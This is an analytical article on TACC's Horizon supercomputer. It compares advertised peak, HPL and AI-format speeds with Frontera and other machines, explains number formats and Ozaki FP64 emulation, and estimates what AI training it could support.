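TACC advertises Horizon as ten times as fast as Frontera for simulation and more than 100 times as fast as "today's systems" for AI. The speeds quoted for its 4,000 GPUs run from 132 petaflops to 80 exaflops (an exaflops is 1,000 petaflops). The range is so wide because the figures are for different number formats and include both measurements and theoretical limits.

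### Number formats

A computer stores a non-whole number in a fixed number of bits. FP64, the 64-bit format, keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP16 keeps about three. BF16 also has 16 bits and keeps slightly fewer digits than FP16, but it covers a much wider range of sizes. FP4 can represent at most 16 different values. Numbers with fewer bits take up less memory and need simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once.

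Simulations mostly need FP64 because each step starts from the result of the last one. Over thousands of steps, small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the answer. Neural networks tolerate these errors much better. NVIDIA explains that nearly all of a network's computation consists of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers, and that many of the small errors in those sums cancel out. NVIDIA has therefore added shorter formats to its chips, with FP8 in the generation before Blackwell and FP4 in Blackwell.

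The data sheet from NVIDIA (2026) shows how much speed a Blackwell GPU gains from each format:

| Format | Main use | Peak per GPU, ordinary arithmetic | Peak of 4,000 GPUs | TACC's advertised figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | Simulation | 0.04 petaflops | 0.16 exaflops | 0.14 or 0.16 exaflops |
| BF16/FP16 | Training AI models | 2.5 petaflops | 10 exaflops | 20 exaflops |
| FP8 | Training and running AI models | 5 petaflops | 20 exaflops | 40 exaflops |
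| FP4 | Mostly running trained models | 10 petaflops | 40 exaflops | 80 exaflops |

### Peak speed, HPL and real programs

Peak performance is the speed the chips would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. It is calculated by multiplication rather than measured by running a program. High-Performance Linpack (HPL), the test behind the TOP500 list of supercomputers, measures a machine's speed as it solves a very large system of linear equations in FP64. This task suits most supercomputers because each number a chip fetches from memory is used in many calculations. The top-ranked machine, LineShine in China, reaches about 80 percent of its peak on HPL, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

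Many research programs run far below a machine's peak speed. Another test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), is closer to simulations of heat or fluids, in which a chip does little arithmetic on each number before it needs the next one. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, reaches 1,809 petaflops on HPL and 17.41 on HPCG. In HPCG Benchmark's results, four of the largest machines reach between 0.3 and 3 percent of their peak. The ratio of two machines' peak speeds is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a given simulation will run.

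Yarbrough gives an FP64 peak of 140 petaflops for Horizon's GPU part, while TACC gives 160 in its user guide. The higher figure matches NVIDIA's data sheet. The measured HPL result of 132 petaflops is 82 percent of the higher peak, which is close to LineShine's share, but 94 percent of the lower one, which would be unusually high. The 140 figure may be based on the chips running more slowly under sustained load.

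The figures for the complete machine are harder to reconcile. TACC expects a little over 13 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflops) from each CPU node, or about 62 petaflops from all the CPU nodes, which brings Horizon's total to about 222. Yarbrough's projection of 180 is too low for a peak but would make sense as an HPL result. Stanzione gave a figure of about 300 petaflops in February 2026 and widened it to 200 to 300 in August. The Next Platform had originally expected 400. The announced hardware cannot reach even 300 with its FP64 circuits alone.

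### Is Horizon ten times as fast as Frontera?

Frontera had a peak of 39 petaflops and reached 23.5 on HPL. Comparing peak with peak and HPL with HPL gives much less than ten:

| Measure | Horizon, petaflops | Frontera, petaflops | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 peak, GPU part | 160 | 39 | 4.1 |
| FP64 peak, both parts (calculated) | 222 | 39 | 5.7 |
| HPL, GPU part (measured) | 132 | 23.5 | 5.6 |
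| HPL, both parts (if the projected 180 is an HPL figure) | 180 | 23.5 | 7.7 |

The claim that Horizon is ten times faster than Frontera is wrong for FP64 arithmetic, because even 300 petaflops would be only 7.7 times Frontera's peak. Dell Technologies (2025) advertised "300 petaflops—10x faster", and Stanzione's slides also put "10x Frontera" beside the petaflops figure. A peak of 300 petaflops is more than ten times Frontera's *HPL* result, but that compares a peak with a benchmark result.

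The tenfold figure may still be right for research programs. NSF set a tenfold increase in application speed as the target in its 2017 call, long before TACC chose any chips. Stanzione now promises "15-20x for most apps".

Memory speed is a plausible explanation. Each Blackwell GPU can read 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so the GPU part can read about 32,000 terabytes a second in total. By Intel's specifications, a Frontera node could read about 0.28 terabytes a second, or roughly 2,400 for all 8,368 nodes. Horizon's GPUs therefore have about 14 times Frontera's total memory speed, and the CPU part will raise the figure to about 18. A program that spends most of its time waiting for memory could well run 15 to 20 times as fast if it can use both kinds of node efficiently. Programs that need CPUs would have nearly five times Frontera's total memory speed, which is a larger gain than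 in arithmetic speed but still only half of the advertised gain.

TACC can use its Characteristic Science Applications to check this kind of claim, but it has published the 15-to-20-fold figure as a forecast. Stanzione says Vista was instrumental in the "final performance projections". The measured results are for individual programs on small parts of the new hardware. According to TACC, Giustino's team sped up one type of calculation, of how materials absorb light, 80-fold on Horizon test nodes in May 2026. NAMD, a program that simulates large molecules, ran well on up to 512 nodes of Vista. By contrast, Steven Gottlieb's group at Indiana University, which studies the force that holds atomic nuclei together, projects that its next set of calculations will take six months on Horizon.

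None of these results compares the full Horizon system with the full Frontera system. Because TACC planned to close Frontera before Horizon opened, a fair comparison will have to use timings recorded while Frontera was still running.

The gain will vary by program. NVIDIA projects that a four-GPU server like Horizon's will run the molecular simulation programs GROMACS and LAMMPS 1.3 times as fast as four GPUs of the previous generation, the kind Vista uses. NVIDIA projects that MILC, which comes from the physics collaboration that includes Gottlieb's group, will run 2.2 times as fast.

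### Building FP64 results from shorter numbers

TACC's user guide also lists about 288 petaflops for FP64 matrix multiplication "using Ozaki method". The method, named after the researcher Katsuhisa Ozaki, performs FP64 multiplication on the fast circuits for short numbers instead of the slower FP64 circuits.

The Ozaki method resembles long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit multiplications, you can split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. Multiplying each piece of the first by each piece of the second gives 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Shifting each product to its proper place and adding them up gives the exact answer, 7,006,652. The Ozaki method splits every number in two large grids in a similar way, multiplies the grids of pieces and adds the results in a longer format. A Blackwell GPU handles 8-bit whole numbers 125 times as fast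 as FP64, so it can do dozens of small multiplications in less time than one large one. If TACC's figure is right, the method runs 1.8 times as fast as the GPUs' normal FP64 peak.

The method only helps programs that spend much of their time multiplying large grids of numbers, as some in quantum chemistry and materials science do. It doesn't speed up simulations limited by memory speed, and splitting the numbers takes extra time and memory. Accuracy depends on the number of pieces. Numbers in the same row or column normally share a scale, so a tiny number can lose digits if another is enormous, unless the program uses more pieces, which slows it down.

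The method's speed on Horizon is also unclear. In August Stanzione reported more than 300 petaflops of emulated FP64 from 3,072 GPUs, but the November user guide lists 288 petaflops for all 4,000. The two figures may come from different tests or settings.

Emulation will matter more for TACC's next machine, because NVIDIA has removed almost all the FP64 circuits from Blackwell Ultra, the GPU that followed Horizon's. A rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs has an FP64 peak of 100 teraflops, according to NVIDIA, or about 1.4 teraflops per GPU, compared with 40 for each of Horizon's. With Blackwell Ultra, Horizon's GPU part would have had an FP64 peak of less than 6 petaflops, a fraction of Frontera's. The Next Platform calls the newer chips a very bad choice for a center that does simulation.

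### Is it 100 times as fast for AI?

TACC's figures of 20 exaflops in BF16 and 80 exaflops in FP4 work out to 5 and 20 petaflops per GPU. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the same per-GPU speeds, with a footnote that they are for "sparse" arithmetic and that ordinary, or dense, arithmetic runs at half the speed. The chip reaches the higher speed by skipping zeros, which works only if two of every four neighboring numbers in one of the grids are zero. Developers can sometimes prune a finished model to fit this pattern, but they normally train with dense arithmetic. Horizon's BF16 peak for most training is therefore 10 exaflops.

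Stanzione's August slides list more than 60 exaflops in FP4 among the test results for 3,072 GPUs. Those GPUs have a sparse peak of 61.4 exaflops, and no real program gets that close to peak, so the figure was probably calculated rather than measured. The same slides give more than 120 petaflops of "achieved" FP64, which would be 98 percent of peak. The HPL result three months later was a much smaller share of peak.

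Whether Horizon is 100 times as fast depends on which machine it is compared with. Frontera did most of its work on CPUs, which could reach about 78 petaflops in FP32, a common format for AI on such chips. Horizon's 10 exaflops is 128 times that. But Yarbrough compares Horizon with "today's systems", and TACC has a more modern one, Vista, with 600 GPUs. NVIDIA projects that a GPU of Horizon's type will train a medium-sized language model 2.3 times as fast as one of Vista's. Since Horizon has nearly seven times as many GPUs, it should have about 15 times Vista's total training capacity.

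The Department of Energy's largest machines are probably faster than Horizon for AI as well. On a version of HPL that does most of its arithmetic in short formats, El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops, Aurora 11.6 and Frontier 11.4, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). All three measured speeds are higher than Horizon's dense BF16 *peak*.

### What researchers could train on it

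Suppose TACC gave all 4,000 GPUs to one team for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, and the team's program achieved 40 percent of peak. At the advertised 20 exaflops, this would yield

20 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

With dense BF16 arithmetic, the total is 10^25 operations a month. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, so Horizon would have to run without interruption for nearly four months to match it. Companies have trained considerably larger models since. A team that managed to train in FP8 could halve the time. These estimates assume 40 percent of peak performance, which is optimistic for a machine whose fastest links join only four GPUs.

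No team will have the whole machine to itself for months at a time. The largest early-user award is a million GPU-hours, or 3.6 × 10^24 operations under the same assumptions. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text, so the award could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 8.6 trillion tokens. This would take 41 days on 1,024 GPUs, the most a job can normally use, and would have to be split into at least 21 jobs of up to 48 hours each.

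This is a lot of computing for a university group, enough to train a medium-sized model from scratch several times with different data, or to study how a model's abilities develop during training. Groups can also adapt large open models to scientific data, or train a network to imitate a slow simulation. But academics could not use Horizon to repeat a leading company's largest training run, or to test whether a result from a small model still holds at that scale.

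Horizon is also a poor fit for AI services that must run continuously. Stanzione describes a laboratory that wanted to run its own AI system on export-controlled code, which it could not put in a commercial cloud. The system needed 1.5 terabytes of GPU memory joined by NVLink for about 18 months. He puts the cost of the hardware at a million dollars, and nobody else could have used it during that time. A Horizon server has about half that much GPU memory, and no job on Horizon can run for months.

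Companies have far more AI hardware than Horizon. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world has installed AI computing power equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, an earlier NVIDIA GPU model, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). Five American companies controlled about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A Blackwell GPU does about 2.5 times as much BF16 arithmetic as an H100, so Horizon is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, or less than a thousandth of the total. If the five companies' share has not changed, each has on average about 200 times as much computing power as Horizon, though it is spread over many sites and customers.

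### The largest academic supercomputer

Horizon is No. 24 on the November 2026 TOP500 list and the highest-ranked machine at an American university. Yarbrough writes that TACC "continues to be home to" the nation's fastest academic supercomputer, but the top university machine on the previous list, in June, was Texas A&M University's new VISION, at No. 66, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026). Dell called Horizon "the nation's largest academic supercomputer" in November 2025, when TACC was just starting to install it.

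The TOP500 includes only machines whose owners submit a result, and many companies don't. The November list has 27 new systems, the fewest in its 33 years. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links this to AI data centers taking the new hardware. Stanzione complains that almost no Blackwell machines have appeared on the list, although NVIDIA was shipping more than a thousand cabinets a week. If each cabinet held 72 GPUs, NVIDIA took less than ten hours to ship as many as Horizon has. Horizon's rank is therefore a much better guide to its position among public research machines than among all large computers.

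### Should NSF have bought an exascale machine?

Five machines on the list exceed one exaflops on HPL, and three of them belong to the Department of Energy. The Next Platform asked in 2025 why NSF's main computing center should not have one too, since an exascale machine could do at least three times as much work as Horizon. That estimate assumed 300 petaflops for Horizon. The complete machine is now projected to reach 180 petaflops, so an exascale system would be more than five times as fast, and TACC's users would have enough work to fill it.

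The main objection is cost. At Horizon's measured HPL speed per GPU, one exaflops would take about 30,500 GPUs. At $120,000 per four-GPU server, the servers alone would cost more than $900 million, twice the authorized budget of the entire LCCF. Even an order that large might not have helped with suppliers, since Stanzione says orders under a billion dollars "essentially don't matter" to them.

Power is a weaker objection, because NSF could probably have had much more FP64 speed for the same electricity by choosing AMD chips with much stronger FP64 circuits. El Capitan, which uses such chips, needs only about 17 megawatts per exaflops. An exascale machine with Horizon's GPUs would draw about 46 megawatts, far more than the 20 megawatts that the hall in Round Rock can eventually provide. With AMD chips, however, TACC's users would have had to adapt their NVIDIA programs to AMD's software.

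### Will AI agents replace simulations?

Stanzione expects AI to increase the need for machines with strong FP64 performance, although AI models that could predict what a simulation would show might reduce it. In February 2026 he said he was convinced that in a world of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, "we will run *more* HPC, not less" (HPC, or high-performance computing, here means mainly simulation). He also expects fast AI imitations of simulations to become common, but as an addition to conventional simulations.

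There is a good argument for his view. A researcher can set up and interpret only so many simulations in a week, while an agent can submit them day and night, study the results and choose the next ones. AI imitations of simulations also need real ones as training data, and more of them whenever researchers move to a new problem. TACC already plans for agents on Horizon. In its user guide, it recommends running AI-assisted tasks on compute nodes and warns users that any resources an AI process uses will count against their allocation.

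Stanzione runs a supercomputing center and has an interest in this forecast, and he offers little data for it. If he is right, researchers will first face longer waits, because agents can submit more jobs to the same number of nodes. Researchers will then have to decide which of an agent's proposed simulations to run with their allocation.
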